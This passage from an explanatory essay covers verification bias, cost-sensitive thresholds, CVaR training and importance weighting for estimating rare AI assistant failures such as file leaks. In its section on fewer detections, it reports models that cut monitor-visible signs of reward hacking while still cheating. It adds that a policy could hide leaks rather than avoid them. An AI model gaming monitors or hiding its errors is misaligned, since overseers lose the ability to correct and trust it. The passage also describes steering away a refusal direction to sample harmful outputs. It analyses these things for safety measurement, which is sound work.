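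The Prostate Cancer Prevention Trial made such checks on a large scale. It tested whether the drug finasteride prevents prostate cancer. The 9,459 men in its placebo group had yearly examinations, including a blood test for prostate-specific antigen (PSA), a protein that often rises with prostate cancer. Doctors commonly treated a level above 4 nanograms per millilitre as a reason for a biopsy. But after seven years the researchers asked all the men without a cancer diagnosis to have a biopsy, including those whose tests had always been normal.

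In 2004, a team led by Ian Thompson reported the final biopsy results of 2,950 men in the placebo group whose PSA had never exceeded 4 and whose physical examinations had been normal. The biopsies found cancer in 449 of them, or 15.2 percent. The share rose with PSA, from 6.6 percent at 0.5 or less to 26.9 percent between 3.1 and 4. According to the US National Cancer Institute's *Some Men with Low PSAs Have Prostate Cancer* (2004), most of the men with cancer would not have been diagnosed outside the trial.

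The biopsies also changed estimates of the test's accuracy. According to the review *Screening for prostate cancer*, most earlier studies had put its sensitivity at around 70 percent, but most had not biopsied men with a PSA below 4. In *Operating characteristics of prostate-specific antigen*, Ankerst, Chi and colleagues (2005) used the trial's placebo group and found that a cutoff of 4.1 detected only 20.5 percent of cancers.

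Verification bias probably does not explain the whole difference. A biopsy of every willing man finds many small tumours that would never have caused symptoms, whereas some earlier studies counted only cancers that were diagnosed within a few years. High-grade tumours, which tend to grow and spread faster, made up 67 of the 449 cancers and were found in 2.3 percent of the men. PSA was also better at detecting the most aggressive tumours than cancer in general. So the number of missed cases overstated the harm, and the National Cancer Institute warned that more biopsies at low PSA levels would lead to unnecessary treatment.

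Even in this trial, only about 65 percent of the 8,575 men whom Ankerst and colleagues considered had at least one biopsy. If the men who refused differed from those who agreed, the estimates could be biased.

### Which losses can the data repair?

Developers' ability to make up for missing errors depends more on why the errors are missing than on how many are. Statisticians use Donald Rubin's classification, which distinguishes three ways data can go missing.

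Some loss is random, as when a server fault deletes one complaint in ten regardless of its subject. If the record shows which complaints are missing, the rest are a fair sample, and the rates can be estimated correctly from the data alone, with slightly more noise. But if each deleted complaint looks like a satisfied user, the estimate will be 10 percent too low and, as with d, cannot be corrected from the data alone.

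Loss can also depend on recorded features. For example, issuers in one country might check suspicious payments half as often as those in another, and the data might include the country. Statisticians call this "missing at random", although the overall loss is not random. The checked payments are still a fair sample within each country, so the developers can estimate each country's fraud rate separately and combine the results in the right proportions. To do this, they need to know which payments the issuers checked, and every group must contain some checked payments. If an issuer blocks all payments to one type of merchant, as Dhama notes, no estimator can recover the fraud rate for that group from the observed data. Any figure for that group is an extrapolation from other groups.

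The repair also assumes that the recorded features capture everything relevant to both the check and the outcome, and we cannot confirm this from the incomplete data. *A recent survey on instance-dependent positive and unlabeled learning* gives an example in which finances and symptoms determine which patients see a doctor. A hospital that recorded both for everyone could adjust for them, but one that recorded only age could not.

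Missing outcomes are hardest to account for when the chance that an outcome is recorded depends on the error itself, even among cases that look identical in the record. An issuer may decline a payment because of a private alert that the network never receives, or a judge may refuse bail because of something that the court file leaves out. The data then usually allow only a range of answers. Suppose that a lender approves 7,000 of 10,000 applicants and 350 of them default. If all the rejected applicants would have repaid, the overall default rate is 3.5 percent, and if none would have, it is 33.5 percent. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) derives ranges of this kind for comparing algorithms with human decision-makers who know more than the data contain. It obtains exact answers only by assuming that recorded features explain the selection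 and that every kind of case has some chance of selection.

Many of the assistant's leaks probably go unrecorded because of what caused them. If an impostor imitates a colleague convincingly enough to get a file, the same imitation keeps anyone from complaining afterwards. To find out how common such leaks are, somebody has to investigate requests that raised no suspicion, just as the prostate trial examined men who seemed healthy.

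## Does a larger penalty for missed harms solve the problem?

Raising the penalty for a leak is easier than investigating requests that look harmless, because it changes only one number in the reward, while investigation takes staff and time. Cost-sensitive learning is the theory of how large such a penalty should be and how a system should act on it. Its answer is exact when the system's probabilities are right, but unreported leaks make those probabilities wrong, and raising the penalty does not show how large the error is.

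### From costs to a decision threshold

A cost matrix is a table giving the cost of each combination of decision and true state. A simple one for the assistant has four entries:

| | Harmless request | Harmful request |
|---|---|---|
| Share the file | 0 | 1,000 |
| Refuse | 1 | 0 |

Let h be the probability that a particular request would lead to a leak. Sharing then has an expected penalty of 1,000 × h, and refusing has an expected penalty of 1 − h. Refusing has the lower expected penalty when h is above 1/1,001. The assistant should therefore refuse any request with a risk above about 0.1 percent, although nearly all the requests just above that threshold are harmless.

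Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, gives the rule for any matrix of this kind:

threshold = (FP − TN) / (FP − TN + FN − TP)

Each pair of letters stands for the penalty for one outcome, so FP is the penalty for a false positive. The rule uses only two differences: how much larger the penalty is for refusing a harmless request than for granting it, and how much larger it is for granting a harmful request than for refusing it. Both differences must be positive. If refusing a harmless request carried a smaller penalty than granting it, the best policy would be to refuse everything.

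The gaps between rewards are easy to get wrong. In the assistant's actual rewards, a needless refusal lowers the reward by 2 points, including the point lost for the task, so the threshold is 2/1,002, or about 0.2 percent. The simpler matrix leaves out the lost point to keep the numbers round, and a factor of two does not affect the argument here.

Elkan found an accounting error of this type in a published dataset on bank loans. Its matrix assigns a cost of 5 to lending to a customer who defaults, 1 to refusing a customer who would have repaid, and 0 to the two correct decisions. A bank with one customer of each of the four types would lose 5 on the default and gain 1 on the repaid loan, for a net loss of 4. With four customers who all repaid their loans, it would gain 4. The two outcomes differ by 8, but the matrix gives total costs of 6 and 0, a difference of only 6. The threshold for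 lending is still correct, because the matrix has the right difference in cost between lending and refusing for each kind of customer. But comparisons of total losses can be wrong, so Elkan recommends measuring benefits from a single baseline, the bank's position before the decision.

### Rebalancing the training data

Standard learning algorithms aim for accuracy, so in effect they use a threshold of 0.5. A classifier that called every request harmless would be 99.99 percent accurate on the assistant's data. A common response is to change the mix of training examples until a threshold of 0.5 produces the decisions that the costs require. Elkan proved how large the change should be. To make a learner's threshold t₀ correspond to a desired threshold t, multiply the number of negative (harmless) examples by

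t / (1 − t) × (1 − t₀) / t₀

With t = 1/1,001 and t₀ = 0.5, the factor is 1/1,000. If every leak had a correct label, the developers would keep all 100 leaks and about 1,000 of the 999,900 harmless requests. A request that is equally likely to be harmful or harmless in this smaller set has odds of being harmful of 1 to 1,000 in the full data, which is the threshold. The developers must choose which harmless requests to keep at random, so that their mix stays the same. They can instead keep every request and give each harmless one a weight of 0.001.

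But Elkan argues that rebalancing does little for two standard kinds of learner, one of which is the Bayesian classifier. A Bayesian classifier models harmful and harmless cases separately, then combines the two models with the base rate. Rebalancing changes only the base rate, which has the same effect as moving the threshold.

A decision tree repeatedly splits the data on whichever feature best separates the classes. Elkan proved that class proportions have no effect on which feature the algorithm picks under one measure of separation, and the effect is usually small under other common measures. Class proportions matter more in pruning, which removes branches after the tree has grown. When one class is rare, a standard pruning method often cuts the tree down to a single node that puts every case in the common class. Elkan therefore recommends training on the data as they are, pruning little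 or not at all, and applying the threshold to the estimated probabilities.

Medical researchers later found that rebalancing can also do harm. In *The harm of class imbalance corrections for risk prediction models* (2022), van den Goorbergh, van Smeden and colleagues tested three common corrections on logistic regression, using ovarian cancer diagnosis as their example. The corrected models strongly overestimated the risk of cancer and ranked patients no better than the uncorrected ones. They caught a larger share of the cancers at the usual threshold, but lowering the threshold of an uncorrected model had a similar effect. In the assistant's thinned data, the average risk of a leak is 100 in 1,100, or 9 percent, compared with 0.01 percent in reality. A model trained on that data would therefore greatly overstate the real risk unless the developers multiplied its predicted odds by 1/1,000.

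These results may not hold for neural networks. A network learns by small updates, and rare examples contribute little to them, so showing it more leaks may change what it learns within a limited training run, though the labels would still need to be correct.

### Costs that vary from case to case

A single penalty is often too crude. In Elkan's example of card payments, refusing a fraud earns the bank $20, because it may prevent further fraud, and refusing a legitimate payment costs $20 in annoyance. Approving a fraud costs the full amount, and approving a legitimate payment earns 2 percent of it. The threshold then depends on the size of the payment:

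| Payment | Refuse if the probability of fraud exceeds |
|---|---|
| $10 | 40% |
| $100 | 15% |
| $1,000 | 3.8% |
| $10,000 | 2.1% |

The threshold never falls below about 2 percent, because the profit on a legitimate payment also grows with its size.

Höppner, Baesens and colleagues (2022) developed this idea in *Instance-dependent cost-sensitive learning for detecting transfer fraud*. In their cost matrix, investigating a payment has a fixed cost and missing a fraud costs the amount transferred, so the bank should stop a payment when the risk of fraud exceeds the fixed cost divided by the amount. If an investigation costs €10, the threshold is 10 percent for a €100 payment and 0.1 percent for a €10,000 payment. They also trained two kinds of model to minimise this cost directly, instead of estimating probabilities first and adding the costs later. Their experiments on a public dataset and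 a private one suggested that this can reduce losses. Such experiments count only labelled frauds, so a method that saves money on those could still miss a kind of fraud that nobody reports.

*Optimizing risk-based breast cancer screening policies with reinforcement learning* (2022) describes Tempo, a system that Yala, Mikhael and colleagues trained to choose when each patient should have her next mammogram. Its reward weighs earlier detection against the number of screens, and clinicians can change the balance without training a new policy. In simulations on records from hospitals in the United States, Sweden and Taiwan, Tempo combined with an image-based risk model achieved more early detection per screen than the schedules in use. Because the simulations relied on past records, they could credit Tempo only for detecting cancers that were eventually diagnosed. The weights in the reward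 set how much a late diagnosis counts, but they add no information about undiagnosed cancers.

### When the probabilities are 20 times too low

The assistant's developers face the same limit. Suppose that every kind of leak has a 1 in 20 chance of being labeled, and that the training data count everything else as harmless. A model that fits these data perfectly will estimate each request's risk at 5 percent of its true value. A request with a true risk of 1.9 percent gets an estimate of 0.095 percent, just below the threshold of 1/1,001, so the assistant shares the file. The expected penalty for sharing is 19, compared with about 1 for refusing. The assistant grants every request with a true risk of up to 2 percent, although it should refuse those above 0.1 percent.

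Rebalancing cannot fix this, because the 95 unreported leaks are among the examples labelled harmless. If the developers know d, they can divide the threshold by 20 or raise the penalty for a reported leak to 1,000/d = 20,000, which has almost the same effect.

Even a correct average value of d may not be enough. Suppose 8 of the 100 leaks are blatant and people report half of them, while the other 92 are subtle and people report one in 100. The feedback again contains about 5 reports. With a penalty of 20,000, the assistant will refuse blatant requests once their true risk exceeds 0.01 percent, which is ten times too strict. It will share files in response to subtle requests until their true risk reaches 0.5 percent, which is five times too lenient. Since most leaks are subtle, the correction is too weak for most of them. A better correction would use a separate detection probability for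 each case, as importance weighting attempts to do.

### Why dividing by d does not replace the missing reports

Suppose that d really is 0.05 for every leak. A penalty of 20,000 then gives the right average loss:

p × d × 20,000 = 0.0001 × 0.05 × 20,000 = 0.1 per request

A larger penalty can correct a wrong decision. In the running example, the stricter policy loses 40,000 points through needless refusals, and with a penalty of 1,000 points per report it seemed to save only 5,000. With the larger penalty it saves 100,000 and scores higher overall, as it should.

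However, the estimate still depends on about five reports in a million requests. The number of such rare, independent events typically varies by about the square root of its average, which here is 2.2 reports, so the estimated loss is uncertain by about 45 percent. There is a 12 percent chance of two or fewer reports, in which case the stricter policy would not appear better even with the larger penalty.

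To bring the uncertainty down to 10 percent, the developers need about 100 reports, since the square root of 100 is 10. The number of requests is

100 / (0.0001 × 0.05) = 20,000,000

If every leak were visible, the developers would need only a million requests. The variance per request differs by the same factor of 20. It is about 0.0001 × 1,000², or 100, with full detection and about 0.000005 × 20,000², or 2,000, with the scaled penalty. These request counts give a typical error of 10 percent. To be 95 percent confident of being within 10 percent, the developers would need nearly four times as many requests.

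| Leaks per million requests | Share reported | Requests needed for 100 reports |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 1 million |
| 100 | 0.05 | 20 million |
| 10 | 0.05 | 200 million |

The last row shows that the amount of data needed grows as the assistant improves. A training run of only 100,000 requests has a 61 percent chance of containing no reported leaks. The loss estimated from a run with no reported leaks is zero, whatever the penalty is.

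A larger penalty also doesn't give the policy gradient a clearer direction, and reward clipping or GRPO's rescaling can cancel the increase. Without clipping or rescaling, one report in a batch of 1,000 requests lowers the batch's average reward by 20 points, which can make the update very unstable.

Developers who don't know d might choose an enormous penalty to be safe. A penalty of 1,000,000 per report would make each leak count for 50,000 on average. The threshold would fall to about one in 50,000, well below the average risk of one in 10,000. An assistant that could not tell risky requests from safe ones would then do best by refusing everything.

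### Limits on harm and averages of the worst outcomes

Developers can set a limit on harm instead of choosing a penalty. Constrained RL maximises expected reward while keeping expected harm below that limit. A common way to do this is to subtract λ × harm from the reward, raising λ when the policy exceeds the limit and lowering it otherwise. Training therefore finds the size of the penalty, but it still relies on measured harm. If the assistant leaks 100 times per million requests and feedback contains only 5 of those leaks, it appears to satisfy a limit of 10 per million. To enforce the intended limit, the developers would have to allow only half a report per million requests, and they would need to know d to work that out.

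Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* that limits on expected harm also let very safe responses offset a few very harmful ones. An alternative is to maximise the conditional value at risk (CVaR), which is the mean reward over the worst share α of cases, where α is the risk level. When α is 1, CVaR equals the ordinary average, and smaller values concentrate on more extreme failures.

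The assistant's million requests show how much this changes the score. The table assumes that every request without a recorded leak scores 1.

| Share of cases averaged (α) | Every leak scored | Only reported leaks scored |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.995 |
| 0.01 | −9.0 | 0.50 |
| 0.001 | −99 | −4.0 |
| 0.0001 | −1,000 | −49 |

At α = 0.01, the worst cases look positive on average when the score includes only the reported leaks. The 95 unreported leaks don't lower that score, so the measure has no basis for placing them among the worst cases.

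To train on CVaR, an algorithm needs to know where the worst cases begin. Liu and colleagues use a formula that finds this boundary, η, along with the policy:

CVaR = maximum over η of [η − (1/α) × average of max(η − reward, 0)]

Only cases that score below η contribute to the average inside the bracket, and each one's shortfall is multiplied by 1/α. At α = 0.0001, the multiplier is 10,000 and only about one case in 10,000 contributes, so the estimate is noisy for much the same reason as the scaled penalty.

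Liu and colleagues tested such training on Pythia-70M, a language model with 70 million parameters, which had to continue prompts without becoming toxic. A classifier scored the toxicity of each continuation from 0 to 1. Before training, the worst fifth of the continuations averaged 0.460. An existing risk-averse method reduced this to 0.292 when it trained on the worst 90 percent of outputs, and to 0.105 when it trained on the worst 10 percent. Their own method trains a single model that takes α as an input, so users can choose the level of caution without retraining. It also reached 0.105.

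Caution did not clearly reduce quality on this task. In a second task, writing positive film reviews, training on the worst 10 percent instead of the worst 90 percent raised the score of the worst fifth from 0.29 to 0.66 but lowered the score of the worst four-fifths from 0.89 to 0.79. One would expect this trade-off, but the drop is small compared with the variation between training runs.

These failures were also common. In the untrained model, average toxicity was 0.400 even across the worst four-fifths of outputs, so almost any sample contained something for the algorithm to correct. In the assistant's case, the worst tenth of requests would contain 100 leaks and 99,900 ordinary tasks. A much smaller α would focus on the leaks but require far more samples. Liu and colleagues note that there is no generally accepted way to choose α.

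Their objective also calculates CVaR separately for each prompt and then averages over prompts. This helps if an ordinary prompt occasionally produces a terrible response. But if the danger comes from an unusual prompt, such as a message from an impostor, that prompt still counts only in proportion to its frequency. The method needs a score for every response, which here came from a classifier. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that such models are imperfect substitutes for human judgement. If the classifier scored a rare kind of harm as safe, CVaR training would not correct it.

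### Fewer errors or fewer detections

So far, d has been a fixed property of the feedback. But a policy's behaviour can change it, and the penalty then rewards the wrong thing. The expected loss in the feedback is

leak rate × d × penalty for a report

Halving d lowers this loss exactly as much as halving the leak rate, and may sacrifice fewer points elsewhere. With a penalty of 20,000, the stricter policy saves 100,000 points but loses 40,000 through needless refusals. A policy that leaked as often as before but left no trace, for example by omitting the recipient's name from its summaries, would save the same 100,000 and refuse nobody. Raising the penalty increases the gain from both changes and does not favour the one that reduces leaks. This can happen without any intention to hide leaks, as long as training samples some less visible leaks and they score better.

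Google observed a shift of this kind in a model's written reasoning, the text that many language models produce before they answer. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to that reasoning. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) contains the analysis, which concerns a small existing run that was not part of any production model.

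Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the main figures on reward hacking, which means earning a high score by exploiting a flaw in the test instead of doing the task. During training, features of the solutions that are associated with hacking became 26 percent more frequent, while words related to hacking became 61 percent less frequent in the reasoning. Counting only those words would have suggested a large improvement. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 percent to 36.4 percent, so a monitor that relied on such mentions could have caught at most 88.8 percent of the hacks at the start and 63.6 percent by the end.

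The report compares this with a similar run after the removal of "thought visibility", in which mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. This suggests that the penalty on the reasoning caused the drop. The comparison does not show that the penalty caused the 26 percent rise in signs of hacking, since ordinary training can also teach a model to exploit a test. Dragan and Popa use the case to explain why Google does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) gives a similar reason for putting no direct training pressure on the reasoning of two open-weight models. Earlier research had found that models could learn to hide their thinking and still misbehave.

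The same thing can happen with a measure that does more than look for suspicious words. Zhou and Tao (2026), in *A Near-Zero Monitor Readout Is Not Evidence of Behavioral Control*, trained a language model on programming tasks where it could cheat by hard-coding the answer to a visible test. They penalised signs that the model had settled on its final answer early in its reasoning, a pattern that had distinguished cheating from honest work in earlier data. The median suspicion score fell to zero in all six runs with this kind of penalty, but cheating still made up 9 to 16 percent of the answers in three runs and 88 to 94 percent in the other three. In the runs with heavy cheating, the model often began with generic planning or filler, which pushed the hard-coded answer past the part that the monitor measured.

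### Where a penalty still works

The three better runs suggest that a penalty based on a monitor's score can reduce errors, since the single run without a monitor ended with 98 percent cheating. But the six monitored runs used only two versions of the penalty, and runs with the same version differed only in their random seed, so the penalty alone did not determine the outcome. Zhou and Tao also used weak regularisation, so training did little to keep the model close to its starting point. They cite earlier work in which stronger regularisation and larger detector penalties produced honest behaviour.

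The quality of the detector matters too. *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (2025) describes a detector that mostly responds to whether a statement is true and works on kinds of text outside its training data. But it also relies partly on irrelevant features, and the researchers were able to write a sensible answer by hand that exploited them. A policy under strong training pressure may find such answers on its own.

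A penalty is safest when it applies to errors that appear in a record the assistant cannot influence. The company's mail server could log every outgoing file and compare the recipient with the list of people allowed to see it. If the list is accurate, this check catches every leak to an unauthorised address, whatever the assistant writes in its summary. For those leaks, d is close to 1, a penalty of 1,000 needs no correction, and the assistant gains nothing by hiding them from the user.

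When some leaks go undetected but the policy cannot affect the detection rate, developers can still make some decisions correctly without knowing d exactly. The stricter policy gives up 40,000 points to prevent 100 leaks, or 400 points per leak. With d = 0.05, any penalty above 8,000 per report makes it the better choice on average, so the developers would choose correctly even if they believed that d was 0.1 and set the penalty at 10,000. A policy that gave up 900 points per prevented leak would also be worthwhile, but with a penalty of 10,000 the developers would reject it. The closer two policies are in true value, the more precisely the developers need to know how many leaks go unreported.

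## Can importance weighting make up for the missing cases?

Importance weighting gives each case its own correction factor, instead of one factor for all leaks. The term covers two procedures. Importance sampling helps when the base rate is low. Developers draw dangerous cases more often than they naturally occur, then give each one less weight to compensate. Inverse-propensity weighting helps when the detection probability is low. It gives more weight to the few cases whose true status is known, so that each one also stands for similar cases that nobody checked.

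### Two unbiased estimators

Suppose that 10,000 of the assistant's million requests involve an outside recipient, and that these contain 90 of the 100 leaks. The developers replay a sample of 10,000 requests in a sandbox, where reviewers recognise every leak. If they draw the sample at random from all the requests, they can expect to find one leak. If they draw half of it from the requests with an outside recipient and half from the rest, they can expect to find about 45.

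The raw leak rate in that sample, about 0.45 percent, is far too high. To correct it, the developers give each request an importance weight:

weight = natural probability of the request / its probability under the proposal distribution

The proposal distribution is the one the sample is drawn from. Outside requests get a weight of 0.01/0.5 = 0.02, and internal ones get 0.99/0.5 = 1.98. The sample contains on average 45 outside leaks and 0.05 internal ones, so the estimated rate is (45 × 0.02 + 0.05 × 1.98) / 10,000, or about 0.0001, which matches the true rate.

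The correction works for almost any proposal distribution. Write P(x) for the natural probability of request x, Q(x) for its probability under the proposal, and f(x) for the chance that it leads to a leak. The weighted result then averages

Σ Q(x) × [P(x) / Q(x)] × f(x) = Σ P(x) × f(x)

Q cancels, so the estimate is unbiased.

For inverse-propensity weighting, let yᵢ be 1 if case i is a leak and 0 otherwise. Let oᵢ be 1 if somebody learned its true status, and let eᵢ be the probability of that, the propensity. The estimated leak rate over N cases is

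(1/N) × Σ oᵢ × yᵢ / eᵢ

Since oᵢ averages eᵢ, each term averages yᵢ, so this estimate is also unbiased. In the earlier example, users reported half of the 8 blatant leaks and 1% of the 92 subtle ones. With weights of 2 and 100, the average total is 4 × 2 + 0.92 × 100 = 100 leaks. A uniform weight of 20 gives a similar total, about 98, but counts 80 of them as blatant.

Both cancellations fail when a probability is zero. If Q(x) is zero for a request that can leak, the request drops out of the sum, whatever its weight. A case with a propensity of zero drops out in the same way. As with the merchants whose payments an issuer always blocks, no formula can recover the missing information, because the data would be the same whether such cases leaked often or never.

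When a case has a tiny probability of being reported, the weighted estimate is correct on average but usually wrong. There is a 40 percent chance that users report none of the 92 subtle leaks in the example. The weighted total is then about 8, and a single report of a subtle leak would raise it to about 108.

### Learning from the failures of weaker agents

To draw dangerous cases more often, developers need some idea of where they are. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues at DeepMind studied this problem in two simulated tasks (*Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, 2018). In one, an agent drove a car around a randomly generated track and failed if it hit a wall. In the other, an agent had to keep a humanoid body standing and failed if it fell. After fewer than 300,000 episodes of training, the median humanoid agent fell once in 110,000 episodes. Random testing would have needed more than 300,000 episodes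 for a 95 percent chance of seeing a fall.

A network could learn which starting poses are dangerous, but it would need many examples of falls, and the finished agent rarely falls. The researchers therefore trained a failure predictor on logs from earlier in training, when the agent was weaker and fell more often. The predictor estimated the probability of failure from the starting condition, the stage of training and the amount of random noise in the agent's actions. To find a failure of the finished agent, the researchers sampled 1,000 tracks or 10,000 poses, ran the agent on the one with the highest predicted risk, and repeated this until the agent failed.

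| Median over five agents | Driving | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|
| Episodes to find a failure at random | 1,000 | 110,000 |
| Episodes with the predictor | 5 | 33 |
| Reduction | 198 times | 3,100 times |

Including the time to train the predictor, the search was 27 times faster than random testing in driving and 61 times faster in humanoid control.

The team also tried a simpler method, rerunning the starting conditions that had caused failures in training. This often worked better than random testing, but one humanoid agent passed every rerun, and an agent can learn to handle those particular cases while still failing on others.

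Estimating the failure rate is harder than finding one failure, because the sample has to cover every kind of failure. Since the weighted estimate is unbiased, its variance depends only on the mean square of the weighted results, which is

Σ Q(x) × [P(x) / Q(x)]² × f(x) = Σ P(x)² × f(x) / Q(x)

By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, this sum is smallest when Q(x) is proportional to P(x) × √f(x). Testers should therefore oversample cases in proportion to the square root of their risk, f(x). In practice, they draw cases at their natural rates, estimate f(x) with the predictor, and run the agent on each case with probability equal to the square root of that estimate.

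The square root may seem timid, but the assistant's two groups of requests show why it is right:

| Draws from the outside group | Requests needed, relative to natural sampling |
|---|---|
| 1% (natural rate) | 1 |
| 23% (square-root rule) | 0.17 |
| 50% | 0.22 |
| 90% (in proportion to risk) | 1 |

Sampling in proportion to risk is no better than natural sampling. It selects so few internal requests that a leak among them gets a weight of 9.9, and the estimate varies widely depending on whether the sample includes such a leak.

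With the square-root rule, Uesato and colleagues needed 750 driving episodes to have a 95 percent chance of estimating within a factor of three of the true value, compared with 11,000 for random testing. For the humanoid, they needed 15,000 instead of 510,000. These 14-fold and 34-fold reductions are much smaller than those for finding a single failure.

Better estimates also helped the researchers choose between agents. They compared 50 versions of a humanoid agent from different points in training. Random testing found no failures in 36 of them, so it could not rank those versions. With the weighted method, they selected one that was more than three times as reliable. Reliability did not rise steadily during training, so taking the last version would have been a poor choice.

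This assumes that weak and strong agents fail in related ways. In the simplest case, the probability of failure is a product g(x) × h(agent), where g is the difficulty of the situation and h is the fallibility of the agent. If an earlier version fails 100 times as often, it provides 100 times as many examples of failure for learning g. Even a large error in the predictor's estimate of h is harmless, because doubling every predicted risk changes neither the ranking of the cases nor the proposal distribution.

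But if the finished agent fails in a way that its predecessors did not, the predictor will select the wrong cases to test, and most estimates of the failure rate will be too low. Training might cause this by removing the failures that earlier versions had and leaving the others. An early version of the assistant might attach payroll files carelessly, while the finished one is fooled only by skilled impostors. To guard against this, testers can run random tests alongside the weighted ones, which at most doubles the amount of testing. The simulators also detected every crash and fall, but if the assistant's developers trained a predictor on user reports, it would learn to predict the leaks that people notice rather than all leaks.

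### Sampling from an unsafe copy of a language model

A language model adds another source of rare failures because it can answer the same query differently each time. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave 313 harmful requests to five safety-trained models, without trying to get around that training. They first took one answer per request, with the model always choosing its most probable next token, and then sampled 10,000 answers per request at random. Another model judged whether each answer was harmful.

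| Model | Requests with a harmful answer: one answer each | 10,000 answers each |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The judge may have wrongly flagged some of the answers counted as harmful in the last column. If it flagged one in 10,000 harmless answers, it would flag at least one answer for 63 percent of the requests even if every answer were harmless. The result for Olmo suggests that the judge errs less often than that on Olmo's refusals, but it could be less reliable on other models' answers.

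Sampling 10,000 answers to every request is expensive, so the researchers built an unsafe copy of each model to serve as the proposal distribution. They used activation steering, which changes a model's internal activations while it runs. They averaged the activations for harmful requests and for harmless ones, and took the difference as a "refusal direction". Partly removing that direction from the activations makes the model refuse less often. They then sampled answers from this steered copy and weighted each harmful one by

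probability of the answer under the original model / its probability under the steered copy

Each probability is the product of token probabilities that the models already calculate. If the copy is 1,000 times as likely as the original to write a particular harmful answer, that answer gets a weight of 0.001.

Strong steering produces more harmful answers, but the original model may almost never give those answers, in which case the weights vary enormously. To keep the steered copy close to the original, the researchers either mixed the two models' probabilities at each token or used the copy to start an answer and the original to finish it. Mixing also ensures that the copy can produce every answer the original can. They chose the amounts of steering and mixing using a tenth of the requests.

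This method matched ordinary sampling with only a tenth to a twentieth as many answers. It needed about 500 answers to estimate a probability near one in 10,000, whereas an ordinary sample of 500 would usually contain no harmful answers. The advantage also held for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and for made-up facts, and it was greatest when the behaviour was rare.

The accuracy check compared the weighted estimates with 10,000 ordinary samples and left out requests for which those samples contained nothing harmful. It therefore provides little evidence about the accuracy of the smallest estimates, such as 5 in a trillion for Phi-4 on one request. Samples from a copy that favours one kind of harmful answer could also miss another kind that the original sometimes gives, even though the copy can produce both.

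An estimate for one wording is also a poor predictor for another. The researchers had another model rephrase each request 25 times without trying to make it more effective. For a question about spreading xenophobic attitudes, one rewording raised Phi-4's probability of a harmful answer from about one in a million to 19 percent. The researchers could predict the worst case in a held-out set by combining estimates for many wordings. But they split the rewordings at random, so the held-out set contained mostly new phrasings of requests already used to make the prediction.

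The method requires access to the model's weights, and the experiments covered only single answers from models that do not reason at length before answering. It also needs a reliable judge, because importance sampling can make up for a low p but not for a low d. For example, a copy of the assistant steered to share files too freely would produce many leaks to study, but those leaks would count as zero if the judge could not tell an impostor's email from a colleague's.

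Training could use the same weights. An algorithm could sample leaks from the unsafe copy and multiply each leak's term in the policy gradient by its weight. This would make the gradient estimate less noisy but wouldn't change the gradient itself, so progress would still slow as leaks became less likely. Without the weights, training would push harder against leaks, but it would no longer follow the gradient of the assistant's expected reward.

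### Five cancers that stand for fifty

When the truth is known for only a few cases, inverse-propensity weighting has to rely on those few. Cronin and Vickers (2008), in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, illustrate this with an imaginary cancer screening programme. Of 500 patients, 100 have an abnormal scan. Doctors biopsy 75 of them and find cancer in 50. They also biopsy 40 of the 400 patients with normal scans and find cancer in 5.

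Among the biopsied patients, the scan appears to catch 50 of 55 cancers, a sensitivity of 91 percent. The standard correction, which the statisticians Colin Begg and Robert Greenes proposed in 1983, weights each group up to its full size:

- abnormal scans: 50 × 100/75 = 67 cancers
- normal scans: 5 × 400/40 = 50 cancers

The corrected sensitivity is 67/117, or 57 percent. Each cancer among the patients with normal scans stands for ten, so the result depends heavily on how many the doctors happen to find:

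| Cancers found in 40 patients with normal scans | Estimated number in all 400 | Corrected sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 60 | 53% |
| 5 | 50 | 57% |
| 4 | 40 | 63% |
| 2 | 20 | 77% |
| 1 | 10 | 87% |
| 0 | 0 | 100% |

Chance alone could easily produce most of this range. The 95 percent confidence interval for 5 in 40 runs from 4 to 27 percent, which allows a sensitivity from about 40 to 80 percent. If the doctors find no cancers, there is nothing to multiply by ten, and the scan's estimated sensitivity is 100 percent.

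The two researchers then simulated a study of 5,000 people, a tenth of whom had the disease. They measured the test by its AUC, the probability that it ranks a random sick person above a random healthy one, and set the true AUC at 0.750. About 10 percent of the participants, mostly those with high test results, had the definitive check. The researchers repeated this selection five times on the same population, and each time the checks found between zero and four sick people with below-median results. The corrected AUC ranged from 0.550, barely better than guessing, to 0.852.

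Over 2,000 simulated studies, the corrected values averaged 0.758, so the correction removed almost all of the bias. But the middle 95 percent of the values ranged from 0.577 to 0.860, about as widely as in a study of only 100 people who all had the check. The calculated 95 percent confidence intervals contained the true value only 77 percent of the time.

Checking more people helped only if the checks reached the people the test had missed. In one scenario, 60 percent of participants had the check, but almost none of those with low test results did. The confidence intervals then did even worse, containing the true value only 67 percent of the time.

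Published studies had the same weakness. One study of a test for the human papillomavirus reported a corrected sensitivity of 100 percent because none of the women who tested negative and were then checked had the disease. If one of them had, the figure would have dropped to 70 percent. By contrast, a study of heart scans had 32 false negatives and a corrected sensitivity of 65 percent. With 25 false negatives the sensitivity would have been 68 percent, and with 40 it would have been 62 percent.

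Cronin and Vickers conclude that the standard corrections are inadequate when a study finds few false negatives, and they suspect that no correction can overcome a count of zero. Bootstrapping, which estimates uncertainty by repeatedly resampling the data, does not reveal the problem, because if the data contain no false negatives, neither will any resample. In the prostate trial that Day and colleagues analysed, correction raised the specificity of every test and left sensitivity about the same. But only one man with three negative tests had a biopsy, and one biopsy is weak evidence that the tests missed few cancers.

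### Combining weights with predictions in payment data

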